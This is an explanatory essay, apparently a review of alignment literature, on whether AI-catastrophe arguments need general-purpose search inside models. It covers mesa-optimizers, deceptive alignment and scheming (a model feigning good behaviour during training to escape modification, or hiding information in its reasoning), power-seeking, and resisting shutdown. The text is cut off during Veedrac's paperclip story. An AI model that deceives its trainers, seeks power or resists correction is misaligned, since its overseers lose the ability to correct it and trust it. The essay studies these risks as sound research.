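# Whether arguments for AI catastrophe require general-purpose search inside models

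## The question and the concepts it needs

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of them picture the dangerous system as a planner that has a goal, predicts the results of its possible actions, and picks whichever serves the goal best. Those actions may include gathering resources or preventing people from switching it off. Critics reply that nobody wrote such a planner into today's systems, and that training may instead have produced a huge collection of learned rules, each matching a response to a kind of situation. Others think this dispute is irrelevant, because a system that reliably brings about a terrible result is dangerous however it works inside.

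Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is what must be true inside an AI system for an argument for catastrophe to hold, and the second is what AI systems are actually like inside. Showing that a particular network contains no planner would not weaken an argument that doesn't depend on one.

Reading a neural network's source code will not tell anyone whether it plans, because its behavior depends on numbers set during training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Developers set these numbers by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the network's error on training examples and nudges each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress that developers design only the training process. Developers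 do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and they almost never do.

### The argument in four steps

Most arguments for AI catastrophe share a skeleton:

1. An AI system becomes very capable at things like research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. The system reliably promotes ends that its makers did not intend.
3. Resources and freedom from interference help with most ends, so the system acquires them.
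4. People try to correct the system, fail, and lose control for good.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets this out in six premises, adding, for instance, that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build such systems. He put the chance of all six being true by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

Search here means computing a plan by considering possible actions, subproblems or constraints in light of a goal. None of the four lines above mentions search, but a premise about it could enter at any of them, and its role would be different in each.

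At step 1, a system arguably has to work out plans to become good enough at strategy or engineering. Besides capability, Carlsmith's first premise requires that systems have objectives, use a model of how the world works to form plans for reaching them, and carry out those plans. At step 2, on one account, which is based on search, a system reliably promotes an end when it represents that end and selects its actions by it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a less demanding definition that leaves out internal states, and counts a chess program as agentic if it moves reliably toward checkmate whatever the opponent plays.

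Search probably matters most at step 3. This step relies on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that often go by this name: that power is useful for most goals, that intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim supports the catastrophe argument, and it does not follow from the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

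For a model to pursue something because it is useful, some mechanism must connect the usefulness to the behaviour. Planning is an obvious one, since a planner working out consequences can find that more computing power would help, even if training never rewarded acquiring it. A bundle of learned rules would need another mechanism. Perhaps gathering resources often led to reward in training, and the habit carried over to new settings.

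By step 4, people are resisting, possibly in ways that training never covered, so the outcome depends heavily on how the system copes with new obstacles. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) identifies two further premises between instrumental convergence and disaster: that developers cannot be very confident, before deployment, of having trained out the tendency to pursue power, and that a superhuman system with this tendency would pose catastrophic risks. Neither premise is about search, although someone defending them might well appeal to it.

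### A small grid, solved twice

A square grid has columns a to c and rows 1 to 3, labelled as on a chessboard. A wall fills b1. A piece starts on a1 and has to reach c1, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right.

One way to solve this is A* (pronounced "A-star"), a route-finding algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. Given a map, a start and a goal, A* grows routes outward from the start. At each stage it extends the route with the smallest $g + h$, where $g$ is the number of moves so far and $h$ is an estimate of the moves remaining. (Textbooks call $h$ a "heuristic". In the debate about neural networks, the word usually means a learned rule that maps a kind of situation to a response without working out consequences at the time.) Here $h$ is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. From a1 the only open move is up to a2, which scores $1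 + 3 = 4$. From a2 the piece could go up to a3, scoring $2 + 4 = 6$, or right to b2, scoring $2 + 2 = 4$, so A* extends the route through b2. From b2, c2 scores 4 and b3 scores 6, so A* extends the route through c2, and the goal is one move down from there. The answer is up, right, right, down, and A* finds it without extending a route from any square in the top row.

The other way is to look the answer up. Suppose that somebody has already worked out the best move from every open square, for the goal c1, and stored the results:

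| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | right | down | down |
| **2** | right | right | down |
| **1** | up | wall | stop |

A piece that follows the table also goes up, right, right, down. It reaches c1 in the fewest possible moves from every open square, as A* does, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell whether the table or A* produced them.

If the goal moves to a3, A* is given the new goal and returns up, up, but the table still sends the piece on its four-move trip to c1. Only the a1 entry of the eight stored is still correct, and someone would have to recompute the other seven. If instead the goal stays at c1 and the wall moves from b1 to b2, A* is given the new map and returns right, right, but the table sends the piece up to a2 and then keeps trying to move it right into the wall forever.

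The table fails when the wall moves, but when the goal moves, it still takes the piece by the shortest route to what is now the wrong square, which is more awkward for safety. So a system without any search can reliably promote an unintended end, at least while its surroundings resemble those it was built for.

Searching and being retargetable are separate properties. A system is retargetable if changing one input or component, and leaving the rest alone, makes it serve a different goal. A larger table, with an entry for every pair of square and goal ($8 \times 8 = 64$ entries in all), would be retargetable but would not search. Its user could look up the right move for any goal without any consequences being worked out. A version of A* whose programmer wrote c1 into the distance estimate, the stopping test and a dozen other places would search, but no single change would make it search for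 a route to a3. The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes general-purpose search as a procedure that takes in any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a procedure combines the two properties and extends them to far more goals than a grid has squares.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, names the contrast between A* and the table. Direct optimisation works out the best action at the time of choice. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from situations to good actions beforehand, then applies it when a choice is needed. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it out over time. Here, the computation used to learn the mapping is spread over the choices that later rely on it.

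The mathematics is short. Let $x$ be a situation, $y$ a candidate answer and $f(y;x)$ the cost of that answer in that situation. On the grid, $x$ is the square the piece stands on, $y$ a route, and $f$ the length of the route (infinite if it misses the goal). A direct optimiser receives $x$ and computes

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x).$$

An amortised optimiser is a function $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$. One way to train it is to choose $\theta$ so that the average loss $\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);x)$ is low across the situations $x$ seen in training. After training, each answer takes one evaluation of the function. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from an image model in which amortisation cuts the time for a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems from 8 seconds to 0.4 milliseconds.

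Amos calls a model fully amortised if it never uses $f$ after training. This is why moving the goal on the grid did not change the small table's output. The goal c1 was part of $f$, which the table could not access after training. In the 64-entry table, the goal is part of $x$, so the output can change when the goal moves.

Many real systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, searched a tree of possible moves, using learned networks to suggest which moves to examine and to estimate how good a position was. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid too, though mostly amortised. He thinks people are also hybrids, who handle familiar tasks automatically but can plan deliberately when a task is new and important enough. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's essay, therefore treats the two kinds as ends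 of a spectrum.

Millidge argues that the difference matters for safety because a direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, whereas an amortised one can only generalise from its training data and will tend to stay near its past behaviour. How reassuring this is depends on how far learned functions generalise, and Millidge's pessimism about that dates from 2022. Training a network is an amortised method, but this does not settle which kind of optimiser results, because, as Millidge points out, the learned function might itself contain a direct optimiser. This could happen if the best way to get good answers on the training problems is to learn to solve them on the spot. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already named this possibility a mesa-optimizer,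 meaning a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally.

### Where the search could be

"Inside the model" is ambiguous, because a modern AI system can search in at least three places.

A model could search within one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output that produces one move or one word. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, so it cannot run longer on harder problems. Millidge therefore doubts that powerful search can fit within one, but allows that larger networks or new designs could make it possible.

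A language model could search in its written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Each word it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so it can write down an option, explore it partway, reject it and try another. The limit on steps in a single pass then matters much less. In 2022, Millidge called this kind of search a very basic form of direct optimisation. People can read most of the written steps, although Millidge notes that a model might in principle hide extra information in its wording for later passes to use.

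The search could also run in an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, as AlphaGo's tree search did. What Tarsney calls language agents also work this way. A user states an objective, a language model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back so that the plan can be revised.

A critic could therefore be right that a language model's forward pass contains only heuristics, even if the deployed system does search. Search by the whole system would be enough for Carlsmith's argument, which allows a planner to consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. Where the search happens matters more to anyone trying to supervise the system. An engineer can read the outer program and the written reasoning, although Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which such reasoning failed to reflect how the model reached its decision.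 If the search happens within a forward pass, the engineer can examine only activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output.

Researchers have four main tools for that:

- A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information, such as the location of the goal, off the activations.
- Activation patching replaces part of the activations with those from another input, to see what changes in the output. If activations from "the capital of Italy is" go into a run on "the capital of France is", and the answer switches from Paris to Rome, the replaced part matters to the answer.
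- Ablation deletes a component's activations, commonly by setting them to zero, to see what the network can no longer do.
- Steering adds or activates a chosen pattern during a run, to push the behaviour in a particular direction.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, the network may not use it, so a claim that a network plans needs evidence from a method that intervenes on the network. On the grid, one such test would be to patch activations from a run with goal a3 into a run with goal c1 and see whether the piece heads for a3. If it did, that would be good evidence of a retargetable component, but not of search, because the 64-entry table would pass the same test. Some researchers doubt that any such test can settle whether a system has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures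 inherit their assumptions about what a goal is, that internal measures depend on how one interprets the internal states, and that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively.

### What "require" can mean

People who say that the case for AI catastrophe "requires" search can mean at least three different things, and different evidence bears on each.

Saying that an argument requires search may mean that search is one of its premises, so the conclusion does not follow without it. We can check this by reading the argument. An argument about mesa-optimizers requires search in this sense, because Hubinger and colleagues explicitly define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has a weaker requirement. It holds that a dangerous system must be goal-directed, and that this takes a persistent internal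 state to keep track of the goal. This is a claim about the system's internals, but it does not amount to search. Carlsmith's argument is harder to classify. The premise is stated in terms of "planning", but Carlsmith also accepts any system close enough to a planner that one could predict its behaviour by treating it as one.

They may mean that a system cannot in practice become dangerously competent without search, whether or not the argument mentions it. A lookup table can handle eight squares, but it can't feasibly handle chess, let alone running a company or evading a security team. But a network doesn't have to store every case, because it can learn rules that cover many cases. How competent a network can become with such rules alone is an empirical question, and the experiments on trained networks bear directly on it.

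Or they may mean that search is our only reason to expect the danger. Carlsmith comes close to saying this in a footnote. We can talk directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, without mentioning agency or objectives, but then we have to explain why we should expect such behaviour. Carlsmith is open to an explanation based on how training generalises, but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on expecting something like planning. Hubinger and colleagues are similarly uncertain. They are ultimately worried about a system that coherently pursues an unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce one, but add that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

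An argument can require search in one of these senses but not another. Tarsney models an agent as always choosing the option with the highest expected utility, without specifying how it computes the choice, so search is not a premise. But the most convincing reason to expect a trained network to behave even roughly like that may be that it plans.

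## Risk arguments that assume planning inside the model

The argument about mesa-optimizers assumes search in its definition of an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective, so producing good results isn't enough to qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs and chose that one, but the cap itself doesn't search. Similarly, most image classifiers were optimized by training for low error but don't optimize anything themselves.

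The bottle cap does have a behavioural objective, the paper's term for the goal an ideal observer would infer from watching it. This may be no more informative than "behave like a bottle cap". A mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer actually uses to compare its options, so a network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective.

### From search to deception

Training scores a network's behaviour against a base objective, such as the reward in a game. For a network that contains an ideal planner, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives like this:

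$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, which maps situations to actions. Training picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The network produces that policy by maximizing its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

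Suppose a network learns to navigate mazes where every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network might navigate competently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network pseudo-aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described inner alignment as the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the training loss, and outer alignment as the problem of matching the loss to what people want.

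The red-door failure doesn't need search, so deleting the second half of the formula doesn't remove the problem. A network that had learned the rule "head for whatever is red" would make the same mistake, because nothing in the training mazes would teach it to tell doors from red things.

The paper's cleaning robot examples, however, depend on search. One robot maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. Vacuuming the floor is the easiest way to do this in training, so the robot looks well behaved, but in a home with a potted plant it may find that vacuuming up the soil works better. Another maximizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, so it scatters the dust and sweeps again. Training never rewarded either trick. The robots find them by comparing the consequences of their actions, and a robot that had only learned sweeping habits would probably keep sweeping. Without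 search, the argument still explains how training could produce the wrong target, but it loses its main reason to expect a network to find new ways to reach it.

Deceptive alignment depends on search more heavily. This is the case where a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective behaves well during training so that training won't change the objective, which it can then pursue later. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions:

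1. The mesa-optimizer's objective extends across updates to its own numbers, so what later versions of the network do matters to that objective.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for a base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does.

A network could have the knowledge in the second condition without searching. But the three conditions lead to deception only if some process works out that behaving well now would protect the objective, and chooses to behave well for that reason. A set of heuristics could produce the same behaviour, for example through a rule to behave well whenever the input looks like a test. Training would then have to produce both that rule and the bad behaviour outside tests, and the deceptive-alignment argument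 gives no reason to expect this. A planner wouldn't need to be trained specifically to deceive, because it could derive the strategy from its objective and its knowledge of the training process.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that training may favour search because a search procedure is more compact than a long list of rules. If they are wrong about that, models may never develop the mesa-objectives that could lead to deception.

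### Whether people are mesa-optimizers

The paper's main example of a mesa-optimizer is a human being. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, but human brains also run their own goal-directed optimization. Their goals differ from evolution's criterion, so people can decide not to have children.

Matthew Barnett objected in the 2019 post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people clearly don't meet the paper's definition. Barnett suggested in the comments that a brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most when making a decision, so heuristics have already ruled out most options before it compares any. Barnett also expected that extracting a coherent objective from a brain would be very difficult. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* similarly describes many humans as goal-directed even though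 their brains contain no built-in goal that they use to choose actions.

This is a much stronger objection to the "explicitly represented objective" part of the definition than to the "search" part. Someone planning a journey or a robbery considers possible actions in light of a goal, even if no formula in the brain scores each one.

Barnett's other counterexample is a small maze game called Chests and Keys. The player gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest takes a key. When keys are scarcer than chests, going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning reward, and a network may learn to do that. It will then keep collecting keys in mazes where it already has more than enough. Barnett points out that this behaviour doesn't require searching for routes to keys, though an observer might think the network was doing so. The network could simply move along the wall until a key is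 in sight, then move towards it. A feedforward network, which passes information from input to output without looping back, can implement this rule.

Barnett therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", taken from Hjalmar Wijk. Its definition, which doesn't mention search or goals, covers any system that performed well on objective X in training but brings about Y in deployment, where Y is so bad that we would rather the system had failed completely.

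Collecting surplus keys is far from catastrophic, though. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, and for examples of people who had been highly dangerous without explicit optimization. Dai suggested that the 9/11 attackers had searched through possible plans. Barnett allowed that terrorist organizations might deliberate in a way that fits the definition, but said the objection was about more typical human action, such as walking around, looking for food or working at a job. This is a large concession, because arguments for AI catastrophe are mostly about behaviour that resembles plotting.

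Another commenter made a related point with three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape during every free moment. Carol reads, exercises and socializes, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, Carol finds all five open one time in 100,000. Alice and Bob would each engineer a situation in which all five fail at once. Bob resembles Carol psychologically, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. The commenter concluded that the important question is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behaviour.

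The example gives good reason not to be reassured that a network consists mostly of heuristics. But it also suggests that search matters a great deal, because the difference between Bob and Carol is an hour spent gathering information and planning. Without that hour, Bob would still walk through an open door, but he wouldn't arrange for five doors to be open at once.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition of mesa-optimization. The danger is that a system's capabilities generalize to new situations while its objective doesn't. Shah would define that objective using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as having goals because this helps to predict its behaviour. Shah thought the definition mattered more for solutions, since a tool that locates an explicit objective in a network's weights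 might not work on a system like Bob, even though such a system is still risky.

Shah also separated three levels of worry. The most general is that a system generalizes in some arbitrary bad way, and the most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah worried mainly about the middle level, where the system can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal that differs from the training objective, whatever its mechanism. A co-author of the 2019 paper largely agreed and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion used to select it.

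Hubinger did not give up on search so easily. In January 2020 Barnett tried to supply the missing example in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A network learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red in training. It could do this with three rules:

- If red ground is to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If it is to the right, swap the two settings.
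- If it is directly below, fire both at 35%.

If someone later paints the pad blue and a crater red, the craft will fly competently to the crater. Barnett then imagined a much more capable agent with the same outer structure, where each situation it recognizes triggers a powerful subroutine such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris".

Hubinger replied that this was just optimization with an objective that changes from case to case. Simple systems might well go wrong without search, but Hubinger still thought capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization, while remaining "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett answered that the subroutines might search, but the failure would come from the outer rules that choose among them.

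Both seem partly right. The lander shows only that a rule involving no search can misdirect a model, and such a rule is more dangerous when it can call on powerful planning. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* offers a wider category, the mesa-controller, for anything that steers effectively towards an objective, including thermostat-like strategies and memorized interventions. Richard Ngo pointed out that this includes any highly competent policy. The category also doesn't settle how competent a policy can get without search, which is what Barnett and Hubinger disagreed about.

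### Wentworth's conditional

John Wentworth has come closest to saying outright that danger depends on search, although only in a parenthesis. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding a model's internal search process and its internal concept of a target we want, such as the user's intention, then pointing the search at that concept. Engineers would set the mesa-objective directly, which would remove the inner alignment problem, but they would still have to pick the right target.

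The proposal assumes that the model has a retargetable search process and its internal concepts correspond well enough to human ones. If either assumption fails, Wentworth writes, it might mean the system "just isn't that dangerous in the first place". This could be the case, for example, if "retargetable internal search is indeed necessary for dangerous intelligence".

This remark is conditional, and Wentworth doesn't defend the condition there. One commenter thought that the systems we care about would probably not perform retargetable search. A model that can carry out $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of what matters is how it came up with them. The commenter saw the absence of retargetable search as a reason to prefer other safety methods, which would hardly be needed if systems without such search were harmless.

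Wentworth came closer to defending the condition in reply to a different commenter, who expected specialized heuristics to beat general algorithms on most of the tasks we train AI to do. Wentworth basically accepted this, but answered that such systems wouldn't be generally intelligent, and that most of the existential risk comes from systems that are. The weak point of this answer is its assumption that a large enough collection of learned rules can't amount to general intelligence.

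Wentworth was asked whether we could retarget an adult human's search, given complete understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it, and said basically yes. As evidence that something in a person's head can take on new goals, Wentworth cited a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting moderation policies for a website. Wentworth added that most people don't really use this ability most of the time, and "mostly just operate out of cache". Barnett would probably agree with that description, but the two disagree about how much the occasional use of search matters.

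### Planners that need not be tidy

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking sets a looser requirement. It requires advanced capabilities, agentic planning (using a world model to plan), and strategic awareness. A system is strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world.

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence covers systems whose misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives. He argues that, by default, we should expect such systems to seek power in unintended ways under some circumstances. The claim does not cover systems that misbehave out of habit, without planning.

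The definition of planning is weak, however. It doesn't require an explicit objective function or an exhaustive comparison of options, and a system only has to resemble a planner closely enough. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the resemblance can fail in new situations. The lookup table on the small grid, for example, behaves like a planner only until the wall moves. Carlsmith's argument needs the resemblance to hold in situations where the useful action is to acquire power, which are probably unlike most of training. Strategic awareness doesn't guarantee that it will hold, since a network could represent the effects of having power without using that information to choose actions.

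Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming discusses mechanism in more detail, and distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In the clean kind, which discussions of AI risk often picture, a "goal slot" is attached to an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, so training could change the goal and leave the engine alone. In the messy kind, a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires produces what looks like the pursuit of a goal, and it is hard to say where the goals stop and the skills begin. Carlsmith says he is not fully clear about the distinction, and he regards the related contrast between brittle and flexible goal pursuit as a spectrum.

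Humans are probably somewhere in the middle of that spectrum. We can often do an unfamiliar task decently on the first try. We also grab cookies without deciding to. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrency.

Messiness makes scheming harder in at least two ways. First, a schemer does its training tasks well only for the sake of something else, and if its values and skills are mixed together, it may do them worse than a model that simply likes the tasks. Carlsmith imagines two people of similar ability applying for a job on a factory farm. One is a compassionate animal-rights advocate who plans to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other doesn't care about animals or money but loves doing the work efficiently. The one who loves the work would probably be better at it,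 because the advocate's horror would get in the way despite their best efforts. This possibility casts doubt on the usual assumption that schemers would perform about as well as other models in training. Second, turning a non-schemer into a schemer could require changes throughout the network, while in a clean design it would require only replacing the goal.

Scheming may also demand more explicit instrumental reasoning than ordinary good performance. A chatbot trained to be helpful, honest and harmless could get much of its reward through well-tuned local heuristics. A schemer behaves well because it calculates that doing so will lead to power, so it must be ready to stop once good behaviour no longer serves that aim. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts to some variety in its opponents but is brittle in other ways,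 and it would need to be substantially more goal-directed for scheming to explain its skill. A research assistant or personal assistant would need more general goal-directedness than AlphaStar, but perhaps still less than a schemer.

None of this makes messy systems safe. Carlsmith says messiness is quite compatible with power-seeking, and offers humans as evidence. This is good evidence, since plenty of people driven largely by habit and impulse have seized power. But those people could also plan, so their example shows that a messy planner can be dangerous, not that a system can be dangerous without planning. Carlsmith accepts that arguments from instrumental convergence attribute goals to models in a sense that justifies talking about strategic reasoning, and names confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways that thinking about alignment could be substantially misguided.

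### Grading the dependence

The arguments differ in which of the three senses of "require" they meet.

| Argument | Search as a premise | Search needed for dangerous competence | Search as the reason to expect danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mesa-optimizers | Yes, by definition | Hubinger's tentative view | Yes |
| Deceptive alignment and scheming | Yes, though the reasoning may be messy | Not claimed | Yes |
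| Malign generalization | No | Barnett thinks not | No |
| Retargeting the search | Only for the proposed fix | Raised as a possibility | Not claimed |
| Power-seeking by planners | Planning, or behaviour much like it | Not claimed | Mostly |

The entry for scheming is the most secure, because a system that behaves well on the basis of a calculation about its future power must perform that calculation somewhere. A language model could do so in its written reasoning rather than within a single forward pass, and rely on heuristics for everything else, as Bob does for 23 hours a day. The entries in the middle column are the least secure, because Hubinger, Barnett and Wentworth were all writing about systems that nobody had yet built, and none of them offered an experiment to show how competent a network can become without search.

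## Risk arguments that rest on what a system achieves

Other arguments for catastrophe start from outcome-level competence, which is the ability to reliably bring about a result, by any mechanism, despite varied and new obstacles. These arguments make no claim about what goes on inside a model.

### Wanting, as seen from outside

Nate Soares observed in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that AI systems were poor at long tasks, such as large novel engineering projects or a series of books with lots of foreshadowing, and didn't seem to want much. (The weakness at long tasks has shrunk a great deal since.) Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Long projects run into surprises, so a system that completes one has to notice each obstacle, get around it and head for the same target again. An observer would see it keep returning to one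 outcome despite the obstacles, which is all Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense".

Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, even with no theory of how it works inside.

Soares adds that a system's target may differ from the one that training rewarded and, like Hubinger and colleagues, cites human evolution as an example. Aliens might have thought early hominids were trying to pass on as many genes as possible, and would have seen their mistake only when humans began using birth control. Soares expects AI systems to end up with a tangle of targets, much like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness. An attempt to shut such a system down is one more obstacle for it to get around.

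This argument does not have search as a premise, but Soares brings search in to explain why anyone should expect the behaviour. He finds it hard to imagine a skilful, persistent planner that doesn't contain "some reasonably strong optimization".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *The Road to Wanting*, reach the same idea by starting with simpler systems. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in varied weather, so it is slightly wantlike, although it doesn't predict consequences, compare actions or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

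Some digger wasps are more flexible. A wasp drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in alone to check for problems, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times with the same result. But when he tried it with another colony of the same species, a wasp abandoned the routine after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

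The wasp that changed her routine behaved as though she had learned from failure, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why she seems more purposeful. They concede that nobody can read her neurons, and that she may only have been following a higher-level rule to skip a step when a certain sort of problem comes up. If so, she overcame a new obstacle without planning, and an outside observer couldn't tell the difference.

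Still, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this flexibility to usually come from planning. A driver who memorizes turns differs from one who learns the street map much as the small grid's table differs from A*. They think selection for success gradually favours minds like the second driver's, with a model of the world and a "plan-searching engine". A reader could accept their behavioural definition of wanting while doubting that search will usually produce it.

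### Competence at any goal and attachment to one

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Soares's 2023 post. He considered a model that can answer the question "Which action would get the most X?" for any X, and that proposes ways around whatever obstacles it would face in getting X. He thought it quite unclear whether such a model wants X in the sense that risk arguments need. Those arguments depend on people being unable to control what the AI wants or to test it, but a user can change what this model pursues by typing a different prompt.

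Christiano accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". If wanting X only means proposing good, adaptable strategies when a prompt asks for X, then a system that completes long tasks has wants, but we can't infer from this whether it would undermine safety measures. Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things in a worrying sense. He thought a system trained to get high reward in many contexts would probably come to want reward, or something correlated with reward in training. But he tied this to general competence rather than to the length of the tasks, and he asked Soares to name a task that AI would not manage until it became "want-y". He suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster.

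The model Christiano describes is retargetable, and he finds this reassuring because the user does the retargeting. (Retargetability isn't reassuring in every respect, since one theorem about power-seeking takes it as the main assumption.)

Another commenter tried to state the best reply on Soares's behalf. In this reply, the inputs and outputs of a language model alone reveal nothing worrying, but a system that combines the model with a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards a fixed goal may want that goal in Soares's sense, even if the model never does. Developers also have an incentive to let the combined system deal with more obstacles by itself, since harder tasks involve too many for a person to handle. The commenter didn't find this convincing as a route to disaster, because developers could change course at many points and still get the capabilities they want.

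Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a full plan for something like a course of biological experiments, because there are too many contingencies, so the plan has to include a reasoner who responds to each result. A critic answered that one can simply query the model again after each result. This seems right, but repeatedly querying the model for what would now best achieve X creates a combined system that keeps heading for X, and so has wants in Soares's sense. This doesn't establish that those wants would be hidden or hard to change. One of Soares's defenders accepted that an AI that only wanted what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but insisted that it would still want things, and that people should settle this before arguing about control.

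It also matters which obstacles a system can overcome. Soares treats a chess program as somewhat wantlike because it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. But as a commenter pointed out, the program does nothing to stop you from flipping the board over. Similarly, an engineering agent might get round every software bug without ever treating its supervisor as an obstacle. As with gathering resources, a planner could work out why resisting its supervisor would help, but learned habits for removing obstacles would extend to people only by chance, and Soares gives no separate reason to expect that they would. The step from finishing long tasks to resisting shutdown therefore relies on planning more than the behavioural definition suggests.

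A later review of Soares's post listed three ways competent systems might still be safe. A system might want to finish its task but want even more to act with integrity. Its wants might be structured so that turning on its makers never looks attractive. Or people might decline to build AI that pursues long-term goals autonomously, and keep humans in the loop. The reviewer thought the post's main point was correct but obvious. In the reviewer's view, investors who lament that AI can't yet run a company and safety researchers who are glad that it doesn't pursue its own goals are describing the same limitation.

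### An agent that forms outside the network

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story in which a model's owner didn't even set out to build the program around it. The model is close to what critics of the search picture describe. It predicts text, and has no wants and no memory between runs. One run gives it the equivalent of perhaps ten seconds of human thought. It contains "a pile of specific hacks" and a vast amount of memorization, but no fully general reasoner. The owner feels safe for these reasons.

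The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that would:

1. ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips;
2. for each idea, ask the model in a fresh run for code that carries it out;
3. run the code.

To produce this, the model only had to recognize that language models can write small programs and that a program that tries many ideas would probably get more paperclips, which doesn't require a goal of becoming an agent.

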